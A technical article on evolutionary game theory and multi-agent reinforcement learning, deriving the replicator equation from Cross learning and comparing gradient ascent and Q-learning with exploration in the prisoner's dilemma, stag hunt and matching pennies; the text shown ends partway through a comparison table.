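# Evolutionary dynamics of learning agents in repeated games, and the case for lenient learners

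## What happens when two learning agents play the same game repeatedly?

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning that studies several agents learning at the same time in a shared environment, such as trading programs in one market or robots that must avoid each other on one floor. Each agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards those that have brought high rewards. The simplest setting for studying this is a repeated game, in which the same agents face the same choice many times and each agent's reward depends on what all of them chose. Two agents in such a game may settle on an outcome that suits both, settle on a poor one that neither can improve alone, or cycle through the same behaviour forever. An equation that biologists use for competing populations predicts much of this behaviour. It also helps explain why agents often do better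 if they overlook some of their bad results early on.

The link between learning and evolution dates from Börgers and Sarin's *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997), which gave conditions under which a simple model of individual learning and a model of biological evolution have the same mathematical limit. Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, extended the idea to Q-learning, a widely used algorithm in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2005), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, introduced lenient learners, which ignore some low rewards on the assumption that a partner's inexperience caused them. Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008), in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, then analysed these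 learners with the replicator equation from evolutionary biology.

### Three small games

A payoff table lists what each agent earns for every combination of actions. One agent picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time, and each cell gives the row agent's reward first. Three tables cover most of the behaviour that two agents with two actions can show. Their numbers come from *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, a survey of the field by Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015).

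| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

An agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it picks its actions. With two actions, one number describes each policy, so x is the row agent's probability of picking its first action (cooperate, stag or heads) and y is the column agent's. The table and these probabilities give the average rewards. If the column agent hunts stag with probability y = 0.8, the row agent earns 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 on average from hunting stag, and always earns 3 from hunting hare.

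A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so both agents defect and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated.

The stag hunt has three equilibria. If both agents hunt stag, each earns 4 and would fall to 3 by switching alone. If both hunt hare, each earns 3 and would fall to 1 by switching alone. In the third, a mixed equilibrium, each agent hunts stag with probability 2/3. If the partner hunts stag with probability y, stag earns 1 + 3y on average and hare always earns 3, so the two actions earn the same when y = 2/3.

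In matching pennies, the agents have opposing interests. The row agent earns 1 if the coins match, and the column agent earns 1 if they differ, so whatever they play, one of them would have done better by switching. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads and tails with equal probability. Many authors use rewards of 1 and −1 instead, which makes the rewards in every cell sum to zero without changing the incentives.

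### Why the target moves

Two agents could settle at an equilibrium, but it is hard to determine whether agents that start out ignorant and learn by trial and error will reach one, because of what they can observe. An independent learner sees its own actions and rewards but not what the others chose. In the stag hunt, the same action can bring the row agent a reward of 4 in one round and 1 in the next, depending on the partner's choice, and to an independent learner this looks like noise in the environment. A joint-action learner instead watches its partner's choices and estimates the partner's policy. This makes coordination easier, but the agent must be able to see those choices, and the algorithm's complexity grows exponentially with the number of agents, as Bloembergen and colleagues point out.

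Treating the partner as noise would do no harm if the partner always played the same action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows this by holding one agent's action fixed. If the column agent in the stag hunt always plays stag, the row agent gets 4 for stag and 3 for hare. If the column agent always plays hare, the row agent gets 1 for stag and 3 for hare. Both are ordinary single-agent problems, in which Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy if the agent tries every action often enough and its learning rate, the size of its updates, shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that an action's chances of success do not change over time.

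When both agents learn, the average reward for each action changes over time. Suppose the row agent hunts stag 70 per cent of the time and the column agent 50 per cent. Stag now earns the row agent 2.5 on average, less than hare, so it shifts towards hare. Stag earns the column agent 3.1, slightly more than hare, so it shifts towards stag. Once the row agent's probability of hunting stag drops below two thirds, hare becomes the column agent's better action. Neither agent has made a mistake, but each has based its estimates on rewards from policies its partner no longer uses. Researchers call this the moving target problem. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from the case of a single agent whose environment changes independently, and adds that the effect is stronger when the agents know less about each other's policies.

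How much a partner's changing policy matters depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it changes how much an agent earns but never which action is better, because defecting earns 1 + y more than cooperating, which is between 1 and 2 for every possible partner. In the stag hunt, the better action changes at two thirds, and in matching pennies it changes at one half for both agents, in opposite directions. Bloembergen and colleagues note that independent learners have performed well in many multi-agent settings, so losing a proof does not mean they will fail. Predicting when they will perform well requires a description of how both policies change at the same time.

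### The replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory supplies one. It began in biology, where no animal works out an equilibrium in advance. A large population contains several types of individual, each type with its fixed way of acting. Individuals meet at random, and the rewards in the payoff table measure their reproductive success, or fitness. The share of a type then grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the current average of the population, and shrinks if its fitness falls below that average. Let x₁, x₂ and so on stand for the shares of the types, fᵢ for the fitness of type i and f̄ for the average fitness. The replicator equation is

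dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

The left side is how fast the share changes. In a stag hunt population with 80 per cent stag hunters, stag earns 3.4, hare earns 3 and the average is 3.32, so the stag share grows at a rate of 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064. With 50 per cent stag hunters, stag earns 2.5 against an average of 2.75, and the share shrinks at a rate of 0.125. A type that is absent stays absent however well it would do, because the share multiplies everything on the right. Adding the same amount to every reward does not affect the dynamics, since only differences from the average count.

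A game between two distinct agents needs two populations, one for each side of the table, with one individual from each meeting at every encounter. The fitness of a row type then depends on the mixture among the column types, and the other way round. If aᵢⱼ is the row agent's reward and bᵢⱼ the column agent's when row i meets column j, the two equations are

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (uᵢ − ū), where uᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ

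dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ (vⱼ − v̄), where vⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢⱼ xᵢ

Here uᵢ is the average payoff of row action i against the current column mixture, ū is the average of uᵢ over the row population, and vⱼ and v̄ are the same quantities for the columns. Each population is the environment in which the other evolves, so the equations already account for each agent facing an opponent that changes as it learns.

The share xᵢ can also be read as the probability that a single agent picks action i. A growing type becomes an action that the agent picks more and more often, fitness becomes reward, and evolution becomes learning. Börgers and Sarin's result shows that this reading is more than an analogy for agents that take very small learning steps. The equation then describes the average drift of their policies, leaving out the luck of individual rounds. Researchers still use it this way. *A potentialization algorithm for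 games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) simulates learning agents with the replicator equation because it follows from Q-learning if one assumes continuous time, little experimentation and average rewards in place of random ones.

For two actions the equations become short. The gap between an action's reward and the agent's average is (1 − x) times the gap between the two actions, so

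dx/dt = x (1 − x) × (average reward of the first action − average reward of the second)

and likewise for y. The factor x(1 − x) is largest at one half and vanishes at 0 and 1, so an agent that is nearly sure of its choice changes its mind slowly.

### Reading the square

Every pair of policies is a point in a square, with x along the bottom and y up the side. The replicator equation gives an arrow at each point, and following the arrows from a starting point shows the path the two agents take as they learn. The same game can look different depending on which action's probability is plotted. Bloembergen and colleagues plot the probability of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, which puts the equilibrium in the bottom left corner, while *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning* (Tuyls and Parsons, 2007) plots the probability of defecting, which puts it in the top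 right.

A fixed point is a point where the arrows have length zero. All four corners of the square are fixed points in every game, since an agent that never tries an action cannot learn about it. Every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point, but some fixed points, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, are not Nash equilibria. Tuyls and Parsons use a stricter test, asymptotic stability, which requires that paths starting near a fixed point stay near it and end at it. Every point that passes this test is a Nash equilibrium.

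Biologists call a policy an evolutionarily stable strategy if a small group of newcomers playing another policy cannot displace it. In a game where both sides have the same actions and rewards, let f(s, m) be the average reward of policy s against policy m. Policy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other policy m, either f(s, s) > f(m, s), or f(s, s) = f(m, s) and f(s, m) > f(m, m). That is, newcomers playing m either earn less than residents against residents, or earn the same against residents but less than residents against newcomers. An evolutionarily stable strategy is always asymptotically stable under the replicator equation.

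In the prisoner's dilemma the equations are

dx/dt = −x (1 − x)(1 + y) and dy/dt = −y (1 − y)(1 + x)

Both agents' probabilities of cooperating fall everywhere inside the square, so all arrows point down and to the left, towards mutual defection. Two agents that start by choosing at random, at (½, ½), earn 2.25 each on average, but as they learn, their payoffs fall to 1.

The stag hunt gives

dx/dt = x (1 − x)(3y − 2) and dy/dt = y (1 − y)(3x − 2)

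Each agent moves towards stag exactly when its partner hunts stag more than two thirds of the time. Both (1, 1), where everyone hunts stag, and (0, 0), where everyone hunts hare, are evolutionarily stable. The mixed equilibrium at (⅔, ⅔) is not, because a newcomer that always hunts stag earns 3 against the mixture, as much as the mixture earns against itself, and 4 against another newcomer, while the mixture earns only 11/3 against a newcomer. The mixed equilibrium is a saddle point in the square, where some paths lead to it and all others lead to one of the two stable corners.

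Where a pair ends up therefore depends on where it started. The basin of attraction of an outcome is the set of starting policies from which learning ends at that outcome, and the basin boundary is the curve between two basins. For these rewards one can find the boundary exactly by dividing one equation by the other and integrating:

x² + xy + y² = x + y

The curve runs from the top left corner through (⅔, ⅔) to the bottom right corner. Starts above it lead to stag and starts below it lead to hare. Agents that start at (0.7, 0.5) are below the curve, so both end up hunting hare. If they start at (0.9, 0.6), above the curve, the row agent still drifts towards hare at first, because its partner hunts stag too rarely. But the partner learns faster, and the row agent turns back towards stag once the partner's probability of hunting stag passes two thirds. The row agent's early movement alone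 is therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

The region above the curve covers about 26 per cent of the square. Tuyls and Parsons describe basin size as a measure of how likely an outcome is if every starting point is equally likely, and they weight each outcome's payoff by it to get an expected reward. For this stag hunt, the expected reward is 0.26 × 4 + 0.74 × 3, or about 3.26, which is much closer to the payoff of the poor equilibrium than to that of the good one. This result depends heavily on the assumption about starting points, because agents that all begin undecided, at (½, ½), are always in the hare basin.

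The learning rule could matter too. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, found that symmetric games with two actions have the same basins under the replicator equation, under rules by which agents move towards their current best reply, and under several others. Their result is for a single population, which corresponds to the diagonal of the square, where both agents have the same policy and the boundary is the point at two thirds. Away from the diagonal, the shape of the curve does vary with the rule. With three actions, the basins can differ even for a single population, and Golman and Page constructed games in which the basins under two standard rules hardly overlap.

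Matching pennies has no corner where both agents would stay. Its equations are

dx/dt = x (1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = y (1 − y)(1 − 2x)

If the agents start at (0.8, 0.5), the row agent favours heads. The column agent profits from tails, so y falls. Once y is below one half, heads loses for the row agent, and x falls too. The path goes through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) and returns to its start. It must close because the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) keeps its starting value, here 0.04. Every path that starts inside the square, except at the equilibrium, is a cycle like this one. Nearby paths stay near the equilibrium at (½, ½) but do not converge to it, so this fixed point is not asymptotically stable.

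### Two meanings of "iterated game"

The phrase "iterated game" has two meanings in the literature, and results about one do not automatically hold for the other. In *An Evolutionary Dynamical Analysis of Multi-Agent Learning in Iterated Games* (Tuyls, 't Hoen and Vanschoenwinkel, 2005), it means a game that Q-learners play repeatedly. Each reward changes an agent's policy slightly, but the agent does not look at what happened in the last round when it picks its next action. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can therefore learn only one number, its probability of cooperating.

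In much of economics and biology, the phrase "repeated game" implies that players can respond to each other. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, study agents that learn one probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and another of cooperating after the partner defected. Always defecting is the pair (0, 0), and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is (1, 0).

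The second probability changes which outcomes can last. Against a partner without memory, defecting always earns more. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that defects for good earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, while steady cooperation earns 3 each time. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium if the agents care enough about later rounds. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a reported rate of cooperation depends on what the agents can remember at least as much as on how they learn. Studies commonly find that learning agents fail to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but Wolfe and Plotkin observe that the experiments behind this finding often let agents learn only a single probability, so they cannot respond to a defection. Two reactive agents have four probabilities between them, so their learning can no longer be plotted in the (x, y) square.

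## Why does a simple learning rule follow the replicator equation?

Börgers and Sarin proved the link between learning and the replicator equation for one rule, a version of a learning model that Bush and Mosteller published in the 1950s. Computer scientists call it Cross learning, after J. G. Cross, who proposed such a rule in 1973 as a model of economic behaviour. A Cross learner stores only its policy, with no estimate of each action's value, no record of past rounds and no model of its partner.

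In each round the agent picks an action at random according to its policy and receives a reward r between 0 and 1. It then moves its policy part of the way towards always playing the action it has just played. The fraction it moves is the reward times a step size α, a number between 0 and 1. If xᵢ is the probability of action i, the update after playing action j is

xⱼ → xⱼ + αr (1 − xⱼ)

xᵢ → xᵢ − αr xᵢ, for every other action i

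The other actions together lose exactly the probability that action j gains, so the probabilities still sum to one. None of them can become negative as long as αr is at most 1, so the rule needs rewards on a limited scale.

A reward of zero does not change a Cross learner's policy, and any positive reward, however small, makes the chosen action more likely next time. With the stag hunt's rewards divided by 4, an agent that hunts stag alone earns 0.25 and becomes more likely to hunt stag again, even though hunting hare would have earned it 0.75. The agent can still learn because the action probabilities must sum to 1, so actions that earn higher rewards gain probability at the expense of those that earn less.

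### The average change in one round

As before, uᵢ is the average reward for action i against the partner's current policy. In any round, one of two things happens to xᵢ. With probability xᵢ the agent plays action i, and xᵢ then rises by αuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average. With probability xⱼ it plays some other action j, and xᵢ falls by αuⱼxᵢ on average. Weighting each case by its probability gives the expected change:

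xᵢ · αuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ · αuⱼxᵢ

Every term contains αxᵢ, so the expression equals αxᵢ times

uᵢ − xᵢuᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼuⱼ

The last two terms together are the agent's average reward over all its actions, ū. The expected change is therefore

αxᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

This is the right side of the replicator equation, multiplied by the step size. The agent never calculates the average reward ū, but ū appears because action i loses a little probability whenever another action is rewarded, and the sum of these losses depends on the agent's overall reward.

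The prisoner's dilemma makes a convenient test. Its rewards run from 0 to 5, so dividing them by 5 puts them on the required scale, as Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls (2012), in *A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, do. This slows the replicator equation by a factor of five but does not alter its paths. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability one half and α is 1. Four outcomes are then equally likely:

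| Row agent, column agent | Row agent's reward | Change in the row agent's x |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 1 | −0.5 |
| Defect, defect | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The four changes average −0.075. Cooperation earns 0.3 on average, defection earns 0.6, and the agent's overall average is 0.45, so the formula gives the same number, 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.45) = −0.075. No single round produces a change of −0.075, and in a quarter of rounds the agent moves towards cooperation.

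The average change matches the replicator equation exactly for every step size because the update is proportional to the reward. Each reward is an unbiased sample of what the action earns, so luck cancels in the average. Rules that respond to rewards nonlinearly lose this property. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, wanted agents to follow a different evolutionary equation, in which an action grows only by the amount, if any, by which its reward exceeds the average. In the example above, cooperation earns less than the average of 0.45, so it should not grow at all. But an agent that judged by single rewards would see 0.6 half the time and so, on average, would wrongly credit cooperation with half of the excess over 0.45. To avoid this error, Zhang and colleagues had their agents store recent rewards, which a Cross learner does not need to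 do, and compare averages over the stored rounds. Their proof requires the number of stored rewards to grow without limit while the step size shrinks even faster.

### From jumps to a curve

The expected change describes what happens on average in one round, while the replicator equation describes a smooth path over time. Let t = αn, where α is the step size and n is the number of rounds, so that each round takes α units of time. In one round the policy changes by αxᵢ(uᵢ − ū) on average, so its average rate of change is xᵢ(uᵢ − ū) whatever the step size. As α shrinks towards zero, so does the time between rounds, and this rate becomes the derivative dxᵢ/dt in the replicator equation.

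A single run should follow the average when the step size is tiny, because the agent plays many rounds before its policy changes much. Those rounds are almost repeated draws from the same distribution, so good and bad luck largely cancel.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the noise fades relative to the drift as the step size α shrinks. When the probability of cooperating is one half, the change in a single round has an average of −0.075α and a standard deviation of about 0.29α. One unit of time is 1/α rounds, so the average drift over that time is roughly −0.075 for any step size. The random part grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. With α = 0.001, a unit of time is 1,000 rounds and the random part has a standard deviation of about 0.009, an eighth of the drift. With α = 0.1, it is 10 rounds and the standard deviation is about 0.09, larger than the drift. Roughly one run in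 five would end the period with a higher probability of cooperating than it started with, although the replicator equation has cooperation falling everywhere.

Learning follows the equation more closely when the step size is smaller, but it also takes more rounds. Under the equation, two agents whose probability of cooperating starts at one half need about 12 units of time to bring it down to 0.05. That is about 120 rounds at a step size of 0.1 and 12,000 at 0.001. The noise shrinks with the square root of the step size, so halving the noise takes four times as many rounds.

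To check the match, Bloembergen and colleagues simulated two Cross learners with a step size of 0.001 playing the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and matching pennies from several starting policies, and plotted the resulting paths over the replicator arrows. The paths followed the arrows closely in all three games. This is a fair test of the derivation, but it uses a very small step and a limited stretch of play, the conditions under which the theory predicts a good match.

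### What the theorem covers

Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, give a precise version of the result for a family of rules that includes Cross learning. Suppose the agents play T/α rounds, where T is a fixed length of time and α is the step size. For any tolerance ε, the probability that their policies end up further than ε from the replicator path's position at time T falls to zero as α shrinks to zero, uniformly over all starting policies. The proof uses a theorem by Norman about learning with small steps. Under Norman's conditions, the average policy's distance from the replicator path and the variance around that average are both at most proportional to α, which agrees with the square-root pattern in the example.

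The result holds for any finite number of agents, even if the reward for a given combination of actions is random. Bauer and colleagues point out that rewards need not lie between 0 and 1, as long as they are bounded and never negative and α is small enough to keep the probabilities valid. If some of an agent's rewards are negative, a large enough constant can be added to all of them without changing the replicator equation.

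However, adding a constant can make learning noisier when the steps have a finite size. If every reward in the scaled prisoner's dilemma goes up by 1, the four changes in the table become +0.8, +0.5, −1 and −0.6. Their average is still −0.075, but their standard deviation is about 0.75 instead of 0.29. The agent now strongly reinforces whatever it does, and the small difference between good and bad actions is harder to see among the larger random movements. Two games with the same replicator equation can thus need very different step sizes before the equation describes them well.

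Börgers and Sarin also considered what happens when their conditions on the learning model fail. The replicator equation still plays an important part in the limit, but there is also an effect called probability matching, the tendency to choose each action about as often as it succeeds. For instance, if an action succeeds in 70 per cent of rounds, the learner chooses it about 70 per cent of the time, even though always choosing it would be better.

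*Homogenization of Multi-agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-state Markov Games* (2025) extends this method from games with a single payoff table to games that move between several states. It uses the same rescaling, with updates N times smaller and N times as many rounds, and derives a limiting equation.

### Longer runs and larger steps

The theorem fixes the time T first and then shrinks the step size, so it gives no guarantee for an agent that keeps the same step size and plays forever. Over a long run, small errors can grow, and the agent can stop learning.

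Errors grow because a run that chance has pushed off its path continues along a neighbouring one, which may lead somewhere different. In the stag hunt, the replicator path from a point exactly on the basin boundary leads to the mixed equilibrium at (⅔, ⅔), but a real pair of agents starting there will almost certainly drift to one side and end up both hunting stag or both hunting hare. Bournez and Cohen, in *Stochastic Learning of Equilibria in Games*, bound the gap between a noisy run and its predicted path for a rule of the Cross type, and this bound grows exponentially with elapsed time. An agent might therefore need an extremely small step to guarantee a given accuracy late in a run.

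That is the worst case, and the approximation is better in many games. Bournez and Cohen show that in symmetric games with two actions, from all but a few special starting points, the replicator path gets close to an equilibrium quickly enough that the number of rounds needed grows as a power of the desired accuracy, not exponentially. Ianni, in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Through Reinforcement*, studies paths near a strict Nash equilibrium, where any agent that switches alone is worse off. These paths converge fast enough to offset the random errors, so the approximation stays good over any length of time. Mutual defection and both corner equilibria in the stag hunt are strict. Matching pennies has no strict equilibrium, and its cycling paths don't correct errors. Bauer and colleagues expect Cross learners to leave the replicator path quickly in games of this kind.

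A Cross learner can also stop learning altogether, because its policy no longer changes once the probability of an action reaches 0 or 1 (*The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, 2020). The replicator equation has the same fixed points at the corners, but a path that starts inside the square never converges to a corner that is not a Nash equilibrium, whereas a noisy learner can end up at one. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, recall Börgers and Sarin's finding that with a constant step size, play may settle permanently on a pair of actions that is not an equilibrium.

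In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose both agents start with a one-half probability of cooperating, use a step size of 1, and happen to cooperate in the first round. Each earns 0.6, which raises its probability of cooperating to 0.8. If they keep cooperating, the probabilities rise to 0.92, then 0.968. Each success makes the next more likely, and the chance that neither agent ever defects is about 12 per cent. In that case, neither discovers that defecting would have earned it more. With a step size of 0.1, the chance of such an unbroken run from the first round is about three in a billion, because the agents stay uncertain for much longer and almost surely try defecting along the way. The trap is therefore compatible with the theorem, because it exists for any fixed step size but its probability vanishes as the step size shrinks.

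A step size that shrinks during play can remove the trap, but the schedule matters. Hopkins and Posch compare two rules in which an agent keeps a running total of the rewards from each action and chooses actions in proportion to the totals. In the basic version, each new reward matters less over time because the totals grow. In the other version, the agent also rescales its totals after every round so that they sum to n times a constant C after n rounds. The average movement of both rules follows the replicator equation with steps that shrink roughly as 1/n. In their example game, one action always gives a reward of 2 and the other always gives 1. With C below 1, the rescaled version has a positive probability of ending at a corner where some agent plays the worse action forever, while for the basic version that probability is zero. The outcomes differ because of the size of the early steps,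 which the replicator equation leaves out.

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, find a similar gap even without sampling noise. They study a biological model of selection, a model in which individuals imitate others who do better, and an online-learning algorithm called exponential weights. All three turn into the replicator equation as the time steps become very short, but with longer steps they can behave in drastically different ways, even in symmetric games with two actions. We can therefore expect learning rules that share a limiting equation to behave alike for small steps, but not in general.

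### One payoff gradient in five learning rules

Cross learners know nothing about the game and learn from samples. Another branch of research assumes that an agent knows how its expected reward depends on its policy and can change that policy directly to increase the reward. Kaisers and colleagues showed that in games with two agents and two actions, the equations for both approaches contain the same quantity.

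Let V be the row agent's expected reward. It equals xu₁ + (1 − x)u₂. If x rises slightly, V changes at the rate u₁ − u₂. This rate is the payoff gradient g, and in terms of the payoff table it is

g = u₁ − u₂ = y (a₁₁ − a₁₂ − a₂₁ + a₂₂) + a₁₂ − a₂₂

Let g be the expected payoff of cooperating minus that of defecting. It depends on the partner's probability of cooperating, y, but not on the agent's own, x. In the scaled prisoner's dilemma, g = −(1 + y)/5, which is −0.3 when the partner cooperates half the time. For Cross learning, the replicator equation with two actions is dx/dt = x(1 − x)g. The other rules use g in different ways.

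Infinitesimal gradient ascent changes x in proportion to g itself. If this would take x outside the range from 0 to 1, the agent uses the nearest valid policy. Win-or-learn-fast is a variant in which the agent takes small steps when it earns more than an equilibrium policy would against the same partner, and large steps otherwise. Weighted policy learning slows the agent down as it approaches the end of the range it is moving towards.

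In regret minimisation by polynomial weights, the agent keeps a weight for each action and plays the actions in proportion to their weights. After each round it multiplies each action's weight by 1 minus α times the loss that action would have had compared with the best one. If the first action is better by g, its weight stays the same and the weight of the second is multiplied by 1 − αg. Dividing the weights by their new total gives the first action a probability of x / (1 − α(1 − x)g). Its probability therefore changes by αx(1 − x)g / (1 − α(1 − x)g), which is the change for a Cross learner divided by a number close to 1.

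The table gives the rate of change of x for all five rules. The last two columns give its value in the scaled prisoner's dilemma when the partner cooperates with probability one half, in multiples of α. For win-or-learn-fast, the values are multiples of the larger step size, because an agent that still cooperates in this game is always losing. For regret minimisation, α is 0.1.

| Learning rule | Rate of change of x | At x = 0.5 | At x = 0.99 |
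|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitesimal gradient ascent | αg | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Win-or-learn-fast | α_min g when winning, α_max g otherwise | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Weighted policy learning | αxg if g < 0, α(1 − x)g otherwise | −0.15 | −0.297 |
| Cross learning | αx(1 − x)g | −0.075 | −0.0030 |
| Regret minimisation | αx(1 − x)g / (1 + αxg) if g < 0, αx(1 − x)g / (1 − α(1 − x)g) otherwise | −0.076 | −0.0031 |

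When defecting pays better, an agent that cooperates 99 per cent of the time shifts towards defecting about a hundred times faster under gradient ascent than under Cross learning. This is because gradient ascent uses the payoffs of both actions at every step, as if the agent tried them equally often. A Cross learner finds out what defecting pays only when it defects, which happens about once in a hundred rounds.

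Kaisers and colleagues express the same difference for any number of actions. Both methods raise the probability of an action if it earns more than some average. Gradient ascent uses the plain average over all actions. The replicator equation weights the average by how often the agent plays each action, then multiplies the gap between an action's payoff and that average by the action's probability. In the example at x = 0.99, cooperation earns 0.3 and defection earns 0.6. Cooperation is therefore 0.15 below the plain average of 0.45, but only 0.003 below the weighted average of 0.303. Cross learning is in this sense gradient ascent with updates proportional to the current policy. Bloembergen and colleagues argue that an agent that has to discover its rewards by playing needs this weighting, because it learns about each action only as often as it takes it.

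When α is small, the multipliers of g in the table are all positive inside the square, so at any pair of policies there the five rules agree on whether each agent moves up or down. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is enough to lead all five to mutual defection. In other games, the agents' relative speeds also matter because they determine the direction of the joint path. Bloembergen and colleagues show that in matching pennies the scaling decides whether the agents keep cycling or settle down.

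It also matters in the stag hunt. With the original rewards, gradient ascent gives dx/dt = α(3y − 2) and dy/dt = α(3x − 2). Adding the two equations shows that x + y grows when it is above 4/3 and shrinks when it is below, so the basin boundary is the straight line x + y = 4/3. The stag basin covers about 22 per cent of the square, compared with 26 per cent under the replicator equation. Agents that start at (0.3, 0.95) end up hunting stag if they are Cross learners and hare if they use gradient ascent. In both cases the row agent at first moves towards stag and the column agent away from it. The column agent's probability of stag is close to 1, where a Cross learner changes slowly, so the row agent's probability has time to rise above two thirds. Under gradient ascent the column agent moves away from stag too quickly for this to happen.

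Kaisers and colleagues also include a form of Q-learning in their comparison. Its equation has the same gradient with the same factor x(1 − x), but adds an exploration term that does not depend on the rewards.

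## What does exploration change?

A Cross learner can permanently stop choosing an action. Most learning algorithms guard against this by exploring, or sometimes choosing an action that currently looks worse. Exploration also changes where learning ends, most clearly in Q-learning with softmax choice (Boltzmann exploration).

Let Qᵢ, the Q-value, be a Q-learner's estimate for action i. After playing that action and receiving reward r, the agent updates

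Qᵢ → Qᵢ + α (r − Qᵢ)

The estimate is a moving average in which old rewards gradually fade. The agent then picks each action with probability

xᵢ = exp(Qᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(Qₖ/τ)

where τ is the exploration temperature. With Q-values of 2 and 1, the agent picks the better-looking action 73 per cent of the time at τ = 1, 99 per cent at τ = 0.2 and 52 per cent at τ = 10. Only the differences between Q-values relative to τ matter, so a temperature means nothing without the scale of the rewards. If every reward in the game becomes ten times larger, τ has to become ten times larger too for the behaviour to stay the same.

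### Selection and mutation

Tuyls and colleagues derived the equation for these learners. Suppose first that the agent updates all its Q-values in every round and that α is small. Each estimate then moves smoothly towards the average reward of its action:

dQᵢ/dt = α (uᵢ − Qᵢ)

Here t counts rounds. Differentiating the softmax formula shows how the policy responds to these changes:

dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ/τ) (dQᵢ/dt − Σₖ xₖ dQₖ/dt)

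Putting the first equation into the second gives

dxᵢ/dt = (αxᵢ/τ) [(uᵢ − ū) − (Qᵢ − Σₖ xₖQₖ)]

The Q-values can now go. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows that Qᵢ equals τ ln xᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every action, so the last bracket is τ (ln xᵢ − Σₖ xₖ ln xₖ). The result is

dxᵢ/dt = (αxᵢ/τ) (uᵢ − ū) − αxᵢ (ln xᵢ − Σₖ xₖ ln xₖ)

The first term is the replicator equation multiplied by α/τ. The second does not depend on rewards. It raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones, and it vanishes when the agent picks all actions equally often. Biologists would call the first term selection and the second mutation, because mutation keeps reintroducing types that selection has nearly eliminated. The sum Σₖ xₖ ln xₖ is the negative of the policy's entropy, which measures how random the policy is, so the mutation term always pushes towards higher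 entropy.

With two actions the equation becomes

dx/dt = αx(1 − x) [g/τ − ln(x/(1 − x))]

where g is again the payoff gradient, u₁ − u₂. In the prisoner's dilemma with its original rewards, g = −(1 + y). If both agents cooperate 5 per cent of the time and τ = 1, then g is −1.05 but the logarithm is −2.94. The bracket is positive, and both agents become more cooperative even though defecting pays better.

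The mutation term comes from the fading of old rewards as much as from the softmax rule. Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos (2015), in *Penalty-Regulated Dynamics and Robust Learning Procedures in Games*, studied agents that score each action by its past rewards, discounted at an adjustable rate, and choose by a smooth rule such as softmax. Without discounting, the mutation term disappears and softmax learners follow the plain replicator equation. The gaps between their scores keep growing, so their choices become nearly deterministic at any temperature. A Q-learner's estimates cannot grow beyond the size of the rewards, which limits how deterministic its choices can become.

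### Updating only the chosen action

An ordinary Q-learner violates the assumption behind this derivation because it updates only the action it has just played. The estimate for action i therefore moves by αxᵢ(uᵢ − Qᵢ) on average per round, so the estimate for a rarely played action hardly moves. Bloembergen and colleagues note that this makes the algorithm's behaviour differ from the model's predictions.

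The difference can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose the partner in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates half the time, so that cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting 3, and let τ be 0.2. An agent with Q-values of 0.44 for cooperating and 0 for defecting cooperates 90 per cent of the time, as does an agent with Q-values of 2.44 and 2. The table gives the average change per round in the gap between the two Q-values. Positive numbers mean a shift towards cooperation.

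| Q-values (cooperate, defect) | Ordinary Q-learning | All actions updated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44, 0 | +0.66α | −1.94α |
| 2.44, 2 | −0.95α | −1.94α |

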